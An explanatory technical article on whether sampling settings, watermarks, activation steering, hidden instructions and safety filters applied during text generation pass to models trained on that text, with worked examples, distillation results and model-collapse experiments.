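# Do Watermarks, Steering and Other Changes Made During Text Generation Pass to Models Trained on That Text?

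## What do providers change between a model's probabilities and the text they publish?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run these models for the public, but they rarely send out text drawn directly from those probabilities. A company may make likely options even likelier, exclude unlikely ones, add a statistical watermark to the wording, push the network's internal state in a chosen direction, or replace the answer with another model's. None of these changes alters the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Developers then train new models on such text, sometimes deliberately and sometimes because it was in text collected from the web, and the new models may take on the changes too. These changes can be called decoding-time distortions, because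 decoding is the step-by-step conversion of a model's probabilities into text.

### One token, from score to text

Models read and write in tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks. At each position the network puts out a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, so that a token $v$ with logit $u_v$ gets

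$$p(v) = \frac{e^{u_v}}{\sum_w e^{u_w}}$$

The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the result. A provider's settings affect which token is picked, so they also affect the context for the next one.

Suppose the text so far is "To make soup, you'll need a", a prompt from an OpenAI help article, and only five tokens can come next. The logits below are invented, and the percentages are calculated from them.

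| Next token | Logit | Unaltered | Temperature 0.7 | Then top-p 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pot | 4 | 64.1% | 76.2% | 80.7% |
| large | 3 | 23.6% | 18.3% | 19.3% |
| saucepan | 2 | 8.7% | 4.4% | 0 |
| blender | 1 | 3.2% | 1.0% | 0 |
| violin | −1 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0 |

Temperature is a number that divides every logit before the softmax. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, a lower one makes the most likely token even more likely, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even. Truncation drops the least likely tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p, or nucleus, sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the table, "pot" and "large" have a combined probability of 94.5% after the temperature step, so a p of 0.9 keeps only those two and "saucepan"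 can no longer occur.

The order in which temperature and top-p are applied matters. On the unaltered probabilities, top-p would also have kept "saucepan", because the same two tokens reach only 87.7%. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested top-p before and after temperature, and did the same with min-p, which keeps every token above a fixed fraction of the highest probability. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, the order changed accuracy on test questions by at most 4 points. That difference is small for a user who wants a right answer, but the order can determine whether a word ever appears in that position in the text a later model trains on.

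Drawing from a model's unaltered probabilities can produce incoherent text. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found this with OpenAI's GPT-2, and when they searched for the most probable continuation instead, the text fell into loops. They attributed the incoherence to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together are drawn often enough to disrupt a passage. Newer models differ in how much they are affected. La Rosa raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3, without truncation, on thirteen models whose weights anyone can download. Six of them lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, mostly because their answers ran on to the length limit or never reached a conclusion. The other seven lost at most 10 points. Truncation recovered most of the loss in the models that had lost the most.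 The less affected models that La Rosa tested with truncation scored no better with it at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0.

Temperature and truncation come late in the sampler, the part of the software that uses logits to choose a token. vLLM, an open-source program for running models, first applies any list of allowed tokens, then removes forbidden words, adds logit biases and penalises repetition. It then divides the logits by the temperature, truncates and draws a token. vLLM's *Logits Processors* describes several of these steps as adjustments that steer a model towards a desired behaviour.

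The bluntest of these changes is a logit bias, a number between −100 and 100 that OpenAI's software adds to a chosen token's logit before sampling. In the invented example, a bias of −100 on "pot" would nearly eliminate that token, raising "large" from 24% to 66% and "saucepan" from 9% to 24%. Because the bias applies to tokens rather than words, the banned word can still appear with a capital letter or split into several tokens.

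A watermark is a statistical pattern that the holder of a secret key can test for, and it too is usually added in the sampler. The best-known kind uses the key and the preceding few tokens to pick a "green list" of favoured tokens at each position. A watermark can also be a temperature change. *Temperature Matters* (2025) describes one in which a hash of the preceding tokens sets a slightly different temperature at every position, and the detector later recomputes those temperatures.

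Users could once control much of this, but the newest commercial models give them less choice. In July 2026, La Rosa found default temperatures of 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.8 in the program llama.cpp and 1.0 in the developer documentation of OpenAI and Anthropic, while Mistral suggested 0.15 for some of its models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* now tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k. Google ignores all three from Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite onwards and plans to reject requests that contain them. In the thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* on OpenAI's forum, a user posted an error message from GPT-5 nano that allowed only a temperature of 1. For such models, the provider chooses the setting used to generate the published text, and the user's request no longer records it.

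### Before the sampler and after it

Some distortions alter the computation that produces the logits. The simplest is a set of hidden instructions, which the provider, or a business that builds on the provider's model, places ahead of the user's message. The network computes every later logit with these instructions in its context, but the reader of the answer never sees them. Google now recommends such instructions to developers who want more predictable output and can no longer lower the temperature.

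Activation steering changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers that pass from layer to layer. While the model computes, the operator adds a direction to them, called the steering vector. The right strength is hard to find. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), which steered the tense and aspect of verbs, found that the strength needed differed between models and between layers of one model, and that changing the sampling method did not reliably stop steered text from degenerating. *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026) tried strengths from 0.1 to 0.8 of the size of the activations. The text was altered but fluent at the low end of that range and plainly damaged at the high end. With one of its two models, several steering directions made the text more predictable than the unsteered version, so steering does not necessarily make prose odd or clumsy.

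Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes classifiers that monitor both the user's input and the model's output. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that, for more recent models, a classifier can stop a request partway through the answer or before the first word, which leaves the answer empty. A developer can have the stopped request sent automatically to a different model. If the first model had already begun to stream its answer, the second continues from the partial text, so the answer contains text from both models. The response includes a record of the switch, but that record is lost when someone copies the text onto a web page.

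Filters also affect some subjects more than others. Anthropic's categories include cyber and biological harm, requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning, and help with developing competing AI models. The company warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the last category. A collection of Claude's answers will therefore have fewer answers on these subjects, or more that come from other models.

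Strictly speaking, only the changes in the sampler belong to decoding. Hidden instructions, steering and filters come under the same name because they create the same problem for someone who trains on the published text, which differs from what the unaltered model would have written. The table shows where each change acts and whether it would already be present in the raw probabilities, which are computed from the logits before the sampler changes them.

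| Change | Where it acts | Present in the raw probabilities? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden instructions | Computation before the sampler | Yes |
| Activation steering | Computation before the sampler | Yes |
| Logit biases, bans, penalties | Sampler | No |
| Temperature and truncation | Sampler | No |
| Watermark | Usually the sampler | No |
| Filters and substituted answers | Selection of what reaches the reader | No |

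### How the text becomes training data

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. The developer starts with random weights and trains them on a huge body of text. GPT-2, for example, was trained on 40 gigabytes of text scraped from the web. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of text. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes them and trains a small addition, so a weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have a width of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or under 1%. LoRA is popular in research because it takes fewer computing resources, but its results may not hold for full fine-tuning or pretraining.

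Generated text gets into these stages by three routes. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher, which may belong to another company. The student's training text then comes from one source under one set of settings, so any distortion is present at full strength. But students also pick up traits of their teacher that are not distortions. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) trained students on the answers of several teachers, each at its default settings (temperature 0.6 with truncation for Qwen-3-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, temperature 1.0 for GPT-OSS-120B). The students carried a measurable signature of their source. When all the teachers were given the same decoding settings, the signature still formed in all nineteen students examined. An experiment on distortions therefore has to compare students of the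 same teacher with and without the distortion, because otherwise it may only be measuring ordinary resemblance.

A company can also use its own models to write training text for the next version, such as practice problems or example answers. Only the company knows exactly which settings produced that text, and it can switch most of them off beforehand. An outside developer who distils the same model usually doesn't know the exact settings and can't switch them off.

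Web scraping is the route people control least. A model's output arrives mixed with human writing and the output of other models, and nobody recorded the settings used to generate it. Scraping can also overlap with distillation. Vicuna, an early chatbot, was in effect distilled from ChatGPT by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations scraped from ShareGPT, a website where users had shared them.

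What the student learns also depends on whether it trains on the teacher's text or the teacher's probabilities. Training on text pushes the student to give a high probability to the token that actually appears. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard objective, which minimizes the sum of $-\log q(x_i)$, where $q(x_i)$ is the student's probability for the token $x_i$ given everything before it. If the teacher wrote "pot", the student learns from "pot" alone at that position. Training on full probabilities replaces this term with $-\sum_v p(v)\log q(v)$, which uses the teacher's probability $p(v)$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. One example then gives the student the whole column of percentages in the soup table, including how improbable "violin" was.

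By default, vLLM returns the probabilities it computed before any bias, penalty, temperature or truncation, though an operator can configure it to return the processed values. A student that trains on the default probabilities would miss the changes made in the sampler at each position, but would receive the effects of steering and hidden instructions in full. The passages themselves still come from the altered sampler. Full probabilities are mostly available to people who run the teacher themselves, and a page scraped from the web contains only text. OpenAI lets developers request log-probabilities along with an answer, but OpenAI's *Create chat completion* notes that support for its parameters varies by model.

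### Three senses of "learned"

To say that a student learned a distortion can mean quite different things, and experiments that seem to disagree have sometimes measured different ones.

The weakest sense is a statistical trace that only a test over many tokens can find. Suppose a watermark's green list holds half the vocabulary at each position, and a student picks green tokens 51% of the time instead of the 50% expected by chance. If the tokens are treated as independent draws, that excess reaches four standard deviations after about 40,000 tokens. No reader would notice it on a page. *OpenMarkX* (2025) illustrates how hard such a pattern can be to see, though its developers trained the watermark into the model deliberately. Over 14,000 test contexts, the tokens that the watermark promoted barely differed from those it suppressed in frequency, length or type, and their parts of speech looked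 randomly split. The detector still caught between 85% and 92% of watermarked texts, depending on the temperature.

A noticeable change is one that a reader could see in ordinary use. For example, the student might repeat a stock phrase, write "saucepan" where other models write "pot", or decline questions that it could answer. A statistical trace is weak evidence of such a change, but a habit that readers can see will normally show up in a suitable count.

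A lasting change is one that survives later training, and both hidden traces and visible habits may or may not last. This matters most for scraped text, because a model exposed to a distortion in pretraining is trained further before its release. La Rosa's results suggest how much that further training can alter a model. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share a pretrained base and differ only in the training that followed, yet when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, Hermes lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro and Llama lost 38. An experiment that tests a student model right after distillation therefore doesn't show whether the change would survive more training.

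## Why would training on generated text teach a model the changes made during generation?

Training on text raises the probability a model gives to the tokens in it. If a provider's software made some tokens more common than they would have been under the teacher's own probabilities, the student learns the altered frequencies, and the text contains no record of what they would otherwise have been.

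### The altered distribution is the target

Take a single context, such as "To make soup, you'll need a". Let $p$ be the teacher's own distribution over the next token, $q$ the distribution after the distortion, and $s$ the student's distribution (so $s$ now stands for the student, in place of the $q$ in the earlier loss formulas). The provider's software drew each next token $x$ from $q$, so over many occurrences of the context the usual loss, $-\log s(x)$, averages out to the cross-entropy

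$$-\sum_v q(v)\log s(v) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,s)$$

Training the student does not change the entropy $H(q)$, which measures how unpredictable the altered text is. It can lower the loss only by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,s)$, which measures how far the student is from $q$ and is zero only when the two are identical. The loss is therefore lowest at $s = q$. The teacher's own distribution matters only because the software computed $q$ from it.

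Suppose that a teacher model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the provider's software adds 1 to C's logit. This multiplies C's value by $e$, from 0.1 to 0.272. Dividing all three values by their new total of 1.172 gives probabilities of 0.512, 0.256 and 0.232. A student that fits the generated text perfectly learns these probabilities in its weights, so it gives C a probability of 23.2% at ordinary settings, with no logit bias in its sampler.

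The size of each training step depends on the gap between the student's probabilities and $q$. The derivative of the average loss with respect to the student's logit for token $v$ is $s(v) - q(v)$, and training moves the logit in the opposite direction. If the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, the derivative for C is $0.100 - 0.232 = -0.132$, so C's logit rises relative to the other two until the student's probabilities match $q$.

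*Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) works through this argument for temperature and truncation. The student starts as a copy of the teacher, and the paper shows that if the teacher writes at temperature 1 without truncation, the update is zero on average. Apart from sampling noise, any effect of training therefore comes from the altered settings, and not from the ordinary resemblance between teacher and student that complicates other experiments. The paper also shows that a student never quite reaches a truncated target. When $q(v)$ is zero, the derivative is $s(v)$, which stays positive, so training keeps pushing the token's probability down. A student trained on soup recipes that never contain "saucepan" in that position would become less and less likely to write the word there, but the probability would never reach zero.

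The theory predicts that if a student has learned the temperature of its training text, sampling from it at a second temperature is like sampling from the original model at the product of the two. To test this, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-30B-Instruct write one answer to each of about 10,000 programming problems, trained it on those answers without checking whether they were right, and varied both temperatures. Without truncation, a curve based on the product alone explained 75% of the variance in scores on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. By the same arithmetic, a student trained on text written at 0.7 and run at 0.7 behaves like the original at 0.49, and the output distribution could keep getting sharper with each generation of models.

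In their most extreme test, they raised the temperature to 2.0 and turned truncation off. About 62% of the resulting answers contained no usable code, and many turned into gibberish in several languages. The model trained on them still improved from 42.4% to 48.1%, provided that truncation was on at test time. Good example programs can hardly explain this improvement, so the shifted token probabilities are a more likely cause.

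### When only part of the text is altered

In a scraped corpus, let $h$ be the distribution of the text from other sources in a given context, and $\rho$ the share of distorted text among all occurrences of that context. The average loss is then a weighted sum of two cross-entropies, and the student's target becomes

$$(1-\rho)\,h + \rho\,q$$

If 5% of the text is distorted and the rest follows $p$, the target for C is $0.95 \times 0.100 + 0.05 \times 0.232$, or about 0.107. The target rises by less than one percentage point, compared with 13 points when all the text is distorted.

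The other text need not follow $p$. If human writers use C much less often than the teacher does, even unaltered text from the teacher would raise C's target probability. The effect of the distortion alone is the difference between the target and what it would be if the same share of text came from the unaltered teacher. That difference is $\rho(q-p)$, which is 0.0066 for C regardless of how often the other writers use it.

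The share $\rho$ can also vary a lot between contexts. People have written plenty of soup recipes, but chatbots may have written most of the text that follows one of their own stock opening phrases. Where 80% of the text is distorted, the target for C is 0.206. A corpus with a low overall share of distorted text could still have some contexts like this.

In a mixed corpus, a habit of overusing something rare should be easier to see in the student than a habit of avoiding something common. Suppose 5% of the text is distorted. If a provider bans a token outright, $q$ is zero for it, but the token loses at most a twentieth of the probability it has in the other text. If other writers use a token once in a thousand times and the distorted text uses it one time in five, its target is about 0.011, eleven times its usual rate.

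### What a real student picks up

The formulas describe an ideal student with unlimited data, but a real one must estimate the frequencies from a finite number of examples. With simple counting, about 20 occurrences of the context would put C's rate of 0.232 two standard errors above 0.100. The 5% mixture would require about 8,300, because the number needed grows as $1/\rho^2$.

Most long contexts occur only once in a corpus, so a student model has to generalise from similar contexts. This makes a distortion easier to learn when it is consistent across contexts. If the provider raises C's logit at every position, every position is evidence for the same simple rule. A low temperature is also a single rule, though it favours different tokens in different places. A watermark's green list usually changes pseudorandomly with the preceding tokens, so learning the list for one combination of tokens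 helps the student little with another.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* that a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a watermark window of $k$ tokens give $V^k$ combinations, a number that grows quickly with $k$. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, on 640,000 watermarked passages of 256 tokens, or about 164 million tokens in all. With no window, the green list never changes and every token is evidence about it. With a window of one token, each possible window occurs about 5,100 times on average. With two tokens, there are about a billion possible windows, more than the number of tokens in the training text. Common pairs still recur, and many pairs shared a list because the hash used in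 this experiment added the two token numbers, but a student has no ready way to tell which pairs share one. The learned watermark was far weaker with two tokens than with one.

More data can make up for some of this. In a version of the experiment where the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities, Gu and colleagues trained it on the two-token watermark for five times as long, with more text. The median p-value of the student's output fell from 0.1 to 0.012. (A p-value here is the probability that unwatermarked text would look at least as watermarked by chance.) The improvement showed no sign of levelling off, so failing to find a distortion after a short training run doesn't show that students can't learn it.

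It is less clear how much the student's capacity matters. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* that a student too small to reproduce its teacher's distribution often spreads its probability too broadly, because the loss is high when the student gives a low probability to any token the teacher wrote. A small student might then learn a blurred version of a complicated distortion. Simple distortions may need little capacity, though. Gu and colleagues also trained Pythia 1.4B on the text from Llama 2 7B. Pythia 1.4B is a fifth of that model's size and divides text into different tokens, but it learned the watermarks with windows of zero and one token about as well as the larger student did.

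### Why a change that averages out can still be learned

Some watermarks are designed to leave every token's probability unchanged on average across all possible secret keys. Their designers call them "unbiased" or "distortion-free", which makes it sound as if a student model would have nothing to learn from them.

One such method uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a number between 0 and 1. In the three-token example, the software writes A if the number is below 0.6, B if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and C if it is higher. Over many random keys, A, B and C come up 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, matching the example's probabilities. But under a single key, the same preceding tokens always give the same number. If that number is 0.93, the software writes C whenever the example's probabilities recur after those tokens. The student is then trained on text in which $q$ is 0, 0 and 1.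 Under another key, the text might have had A every time.

*SimpleMark* (2026) describes an even more extreme case, in which the output is the key itself. Averaged over keys, the scheme's output matches the original distribution exactly, but each key has only one possible output. A real scheme can come fairly close to this. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) notes that with a fixed key, the number of distinct texts one well-known "distortion-free" watermark can produce is at most the length of its key, because only the starting position in the key can vary.

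A student model learns the average over anything that varies in its training text but isn't visible to it. If a provider used a fresh key for every passage, the average would be close to $p$ and the watermark would largely cancel out. Providers have a good reason not to do this, because a detector would have to try every key, and each attempt adds another chance of a false alarm. By Wu and colleagues' formula, a test with a 1% false-positive rate for one key would have a rate of $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, for a hundred keys. According to *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026), a deployed watermark "uses one fixed key on many passages".

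*Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) proves that no detectable watermark can preserve a model's distribution when someone repeats the same prompt under the same key. Some difference from $p$ must therefore remain, and students can learn it in practice. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that all three watermarks it tested passed to students trained on watermarked reasoning.

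A fixed key also makes it harder to measure whether a student has learned the watermark. According to *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, a key can happen to match a common pattern in ordinary text, and its detector then raises too many false alarms even though the false alarm rate averaged over keys is correct. A student's text could therefore look watermarked by coincidence. The same false alarms should appear with a comparison student trained on the teacher's unwatermarked text.

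Cryptographers have built fixed patterns that they believe no efficient algorithm can learn. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) relies on one based on parity. A secret rule selects a few bits from a long string and outputs whether the number of ones among them is odd or even, but a third of the outputs are wrong. Cryptographers assume that nobody can recover the rule from examples in a reasonable amount of time. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) discusses "undetectable" watermarks, which produce text that no efficient test can distinguish from ordinary output without the key. A student couldn't learn such a watermark to any useful degree, because if it predicted new watermarked text better than ordinary text, training a student and measuring the difference would be an efficient test. Green-list watermarks have no such guarantee.

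### Deliberate uses

Developers relied on this mechanism long before anyone worried about it. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) wanted translation models small enough to run on a phone. Translation systems used beam search, which keeps several promising partial translations at each step and outputs the best complete one. Beam search gives better translations than greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, but beam search is slower. Kim and Rush ran beam search with a large teacher model over the whole training set and trained a smaller student model on the results.

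Beam search severely distorts the teacher's distribution over translations by replacing it with one sentence, and the student learned this distortion. The table compares three English–German students of the same size. BLEU measures overlap with human translations, and the last column shows the average probability that each student gave to its own greedy output.

| Training | BLEU, greedy | BLEU, beam search | Probability of greedy output |
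| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human translations | 14.7 | 17.6 | 0.9% |
| Human translations plus the teacher's full probabilities | 15.4 | 17.7 | 1.0% |
| The teacher's beam-search output | 18.9 | 19.0 | 16.9% |

Beam search added 2.9 points for the student trained on human translations but only 0.1 for the one trained on beam-search output, which had in effect learned the result of the search. The student in the middle row learned from the same teacher's probabilities, which the search doesn't affect, and it barely changed. This suggests that the search was responsible, and not just learning from a better model. When Kim and Rush combined the two methods, the probability of the greedy output was 4.1%, so training on the unaltered probabilities seems to have undone much of the narrowing.

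This training also raised the student's perplexity on human translations, a measure of how badly it predicted them, from 8.2 to 22.7. Kim and Rush thought the method worked despite this because a small model could use its limited capacity for the teacher's most likely translations and ignore the rest.

*KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for machine translation, still lists this method as one of the two main ways to train on a teacher's outputs. For language models in general, training on a teacher's generated text is now routine enough that OpenAI offers distillation as a service (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, *Antidistillation Sampling*, 2025). Zhang and colleagues chose the temperature and truncation settings for their effect on the student. With their best settings, training raised Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score on LiveCodeBench from 42.4% to 55.3%. Tuning the original model's temperature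 never got it above 43.5%.

Context distillation does the same with instructions. Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, had a prompt of fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. It worked, but it took up space in front of every request. Simply fine-tuning on the prompt would have taught the model something else. A model that has just read the numbers 1 to 63 expects 64 next, while a model fine-tuned on that list doesn't start its next text with 64. So they trained the student to match, without the prompt, the probabilities that the original model gave with it:

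$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(X \mid C)\,\|\,s(X)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the prompt and $X$ the text that follows. This is the earlier argument with the prompted model as $q$. In this original version, Askell and colleagues used existing text rather than text written by the model. Half was ordinary pretraining data and half came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They stored the 50 highest probabilities that the prompted 52-billion-parameter model gave at each position. The distilled models did about as well as prompted ones on many of the tests, including one for toxic language. Human raters slightly preferred the prompted model, choosing it about 53% of the time.

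Later versions of context distillation train on answers that the prompted model writes, which is closer to what happens when a provider's hidden instructions shape published text. Ye and colleagues used this version as a baseline, with prompts that other researchers had optimised for particular tasks. On a safety-classification task, Llama-3.2-3B scored 30.7% without the prompt and 69.5% with it. After distillation, it scored 83.3% without the prompt. An exact copy of the prompted model would have scored about 69.5%, so training on the task must also have helped in some other way. The three scores for Llama-3.1-8B were much closer together, at 70.7%, 75.3% and 77.2%.

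*When Context Returns* (2026) reused some of the same prompts. To test what had moved into the weights, it deleted all the text in the system prompt, where a provider's instructions go, and left only the markers around that text.

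## Do temperature and truncation settings make later models narrower and overconfident?

If a student learns its teacher's temperature and then writes the training text for the next model, the temperature's effect should build up from model to model. Experiments do find a loss of variety, but random sampling error and a reused random seed can also reduce it, and early studies rarely separated these causes. Far fewer studies have looked at whether students also become overconfident.

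### How the effects build up

Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. If the first model's distribution over the next token is $p$, and each generation of ideal students trains only on text that the last one wrote at temperature $T$, then after $n$ rounds

$$p_n(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T^n}}{\sum_w p(w)^{1/T^n}}$$

With a temperature of 0.5, the three-token example from the previous section changes like this:

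| Rounds of training | Token A | Token B | Token C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.783 | 0.196 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 0.940 | 0.059 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.004 | under 0.001 |

At a milder temperature of 0.9, nine rounds give probabilities of 0.850, 0.142 and 0.008. If the temperature changes between rounds, the product of all the temperatures replaces $T^n$, so a round at 2 would cancel a round at 0.5. Tokens tied for most likely stay tied, however low the temperature is.

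*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that temperature leaves every token with some probability. Truncation sets the least likely tokens to zero, and no later temperature can bring them back. Top-k removes tokens only in the first round, because only k are left after that. Top-p can keep removing them in later rounds: if a hundred tokens are equally likely, a top-p of 0.95 keeps 95 of them, then 91, and after nine rounds only 67. A real student model never gives a token exactly zero probability, but a token missing from its training text needs some other source of text to regain its old frequency.

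Variety can also shrink at a temperature of 1 with no truncation, because every training set is finite. A token with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of never appearing in a thousand occurrences of its context. If it doesn't appear, a student that estimates probabilities only by counting will never generate it, and neither will models trained on that student's text. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) describe repeated training as a random walk whose step size depends on the amount of data. They prove that the training set has to grow every round to prevent collapse, and faster than linearly if the estimates are unbiased.

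Varying the size of the training set can therefore distinguish the two effects. A larger set reduces random sampling error, but it also helps the student learn the sharpened distribution more exactly, so it doesn't weaken the effect of a low temperature.

### Nine rounds under six settings

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy over successive generations of models. Shumailov and colleagues, who published the best-known experiment in *Nature* in 2024, attributed collapse to finite samples, which lose rare cases, and to imperfect models, which give some probability to text that should have none. Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) argued that the method of generation could be a further cause. They also described collapse as a change in scaling laws, in which more synthetic text stops improving the student beyond some point.

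Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) noted in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* that nobody had tested how the generation method affects language models, because each study had used a single setting. Shumailov and colleagues had used beam search, which makes text repetitive even without retraining, so their result can't show how much of the damage came from training on generated text itself.

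Drayson and colleagues ran the missing comparison on two small models, GPT-2 and the newer SmolLM2. They cut Wikipedia articles into 512-token pieces and had the model continue the first half of each piece. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those continuations, had it write the next set, and continued this for nine rounds. Every setting used the same amount of text, so differences between the rows below can't come from sample size. Diversity is a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a passage repeats its own short word sequences. Human text scored 88.8. Perplexity on human text started at about 29 for GPT-2 and 13 for SmolLM2.

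| Setting | GPT-2: diversity, start → round 9 | GPT-2: perplexity, round 9 | SmolLM2: diversity, start → round 9 | SmolLM2: perplexity, round 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered sampling | 94.9 → 99.8 | 58.6 | 90.8 → 91.6 | 14.8 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 87.8 → 25.1 | 44.6 | 83.0 → 24.4 | 23.7 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 84.6 → 70.2 | 48.4 | 82.6 → 57.4 | 19.0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 92.3 → 86.7 | 49.0 | 87.4 → 47.4 | 21.8 |
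| Beam search | 16.8 → 10.9 | 78.1 | 6.8 → 2.9 | 88.9 |
| Greedy | 1.0 → 0.7 | 82.7 | 7.0 → 3.0 | 90.2 |

Both models lost about 70% of their diversity with a temperature of 0.9 and none with unaltered sampling. This is good evidence that the temperature caused the repetition. Most users would consider a setting of 0.9 harmless. By the formula, an ideal student would by then behave like the original model at a temperature of 0.39. The real students may not have shifted that far, because each started from a fresh copy of the original and made only one pass over the data.

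With unaltered sampling, GPT-2's text was more diverse than human writing by round 9, and its score on MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human text, had fallen from 90 to 7. GPT-2 has the "unreliable tail" of improbable tokens that Holtzman and colleagues described, and each round probably trained the next model on more incoherent text. For SmolLM2, unaltered sampling was the best setting, and MAUVE fell only from 91 to 84. Truncation therefore limited the damage to GPT-2 but increased it for SmolLM2. La Rosa similarly found truncation useful only for models that deteriorate badly without it.

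The results only partly fit the simple theory that top-p keeps cutting while top-k cuts only once. If that were right, top-p should do more harm over many rounds. It did for SmolLM2, but GPT-2 lost more diversity with top-k.

### When a random seed looks like collapse

*Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that the random numbers used for sampling in vLLM can also cause a very fast collapse that has little to do with temperature or sample size.

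To choose a token, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. For a single request, this follows the model's probabilities exactly. But if the operator sets one seed for a whole batch, every request gets the same random numbers at the same step, so a token with a very small random number is picked in many unrelated passages. A student trained on the batch learns to favour that token. If the operator reuses the seed when sampling from the student, the token gets the same small number again, and its probability is now higher.

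Liu and Han had each model continue the openings of 4,200 Wikipedia paragraphs, kept 2,100 of the continuations, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on them. They did this for three rounds at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95. The table shows the fraction of four-word sequences that were unique at the start and after three rounds.

| Same seed for the whole batch? | Seeds reused every round? | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
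| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.983 → 0.051 |
| Yes | No | 0.981 → 0.955 | 0.983 → 0.981 |
| No | Yes | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |
| No | No | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

The collapse required both a shared seed and its reuse. In both of these models, a single phrase ended up in at least 99% of the texts. Seven models from five families fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 with a shared, reused seed, but all seven stayed at 0.98 or above when every request had its own seed. Some of the collapse also remained in the weights. When Liu and Han gave the final StableLM-2-1.6B model separate seeds, it recovered most of its variety, but 46% of its texts still opened with the dominant phrase. The effect did not appear at a temperature of 0.7, perhaps because a lower temperature makes likely tokens even more likely, so the random draw changes fewer of the choices.

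This casts doubt on some earlier evidence. Liu and Han examined data released from a peer-reviewed study of collapse in Gemma-2-27B. The study's code gives one seed to the whole batch, and in one round of the data, three quarters of the rows repeated nearly as often as a single shared-seed batch would. But collapse also occurred with separate seeds. Five of eight models drifted slowly, and the other three became incoherent within three rounds while their diversity scores stayed high.

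### What keeping human text can repair

The standard reply to worries about collapse is that developers keep their old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept the original human text and every later generation's output in the training set, and this greatly reduced the damage. Drayson and colleagues report that two studies of image models, one by Alemohammad and colleagues and one by Bertrand and colleagues, found that enough real data in every round prevents collapse. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later work arguing that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and that the effect may be weaker in realistic training.

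This reply works well against random sampling error but is less complete against a low temperature. Suppose half of each training set is human text that follows the original probabilities, and the latest model writes the other half at a temperature of 0.5. The probabilities of the three tokens then settle at about 0.774, 0.174 and 0.052. Token C cannot fall below half its human frequency, because the human half of the data supplies that much.

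If developers instead keep all the text and add an equal amount of new text every round, the human share keeps shrinking. After nine rounds it is a tenth, and the three tokens' probabilities are 0.906, 0.081 and 0.014. The narrowing is much slower than with no human text, where token A passes 0.906 in the second round, but it continues. In this idealised case, keeping the human share fixed protects rare words better than keeping all the earlier text. Generating the new text at a temperature of 1 would also prevent the problem.

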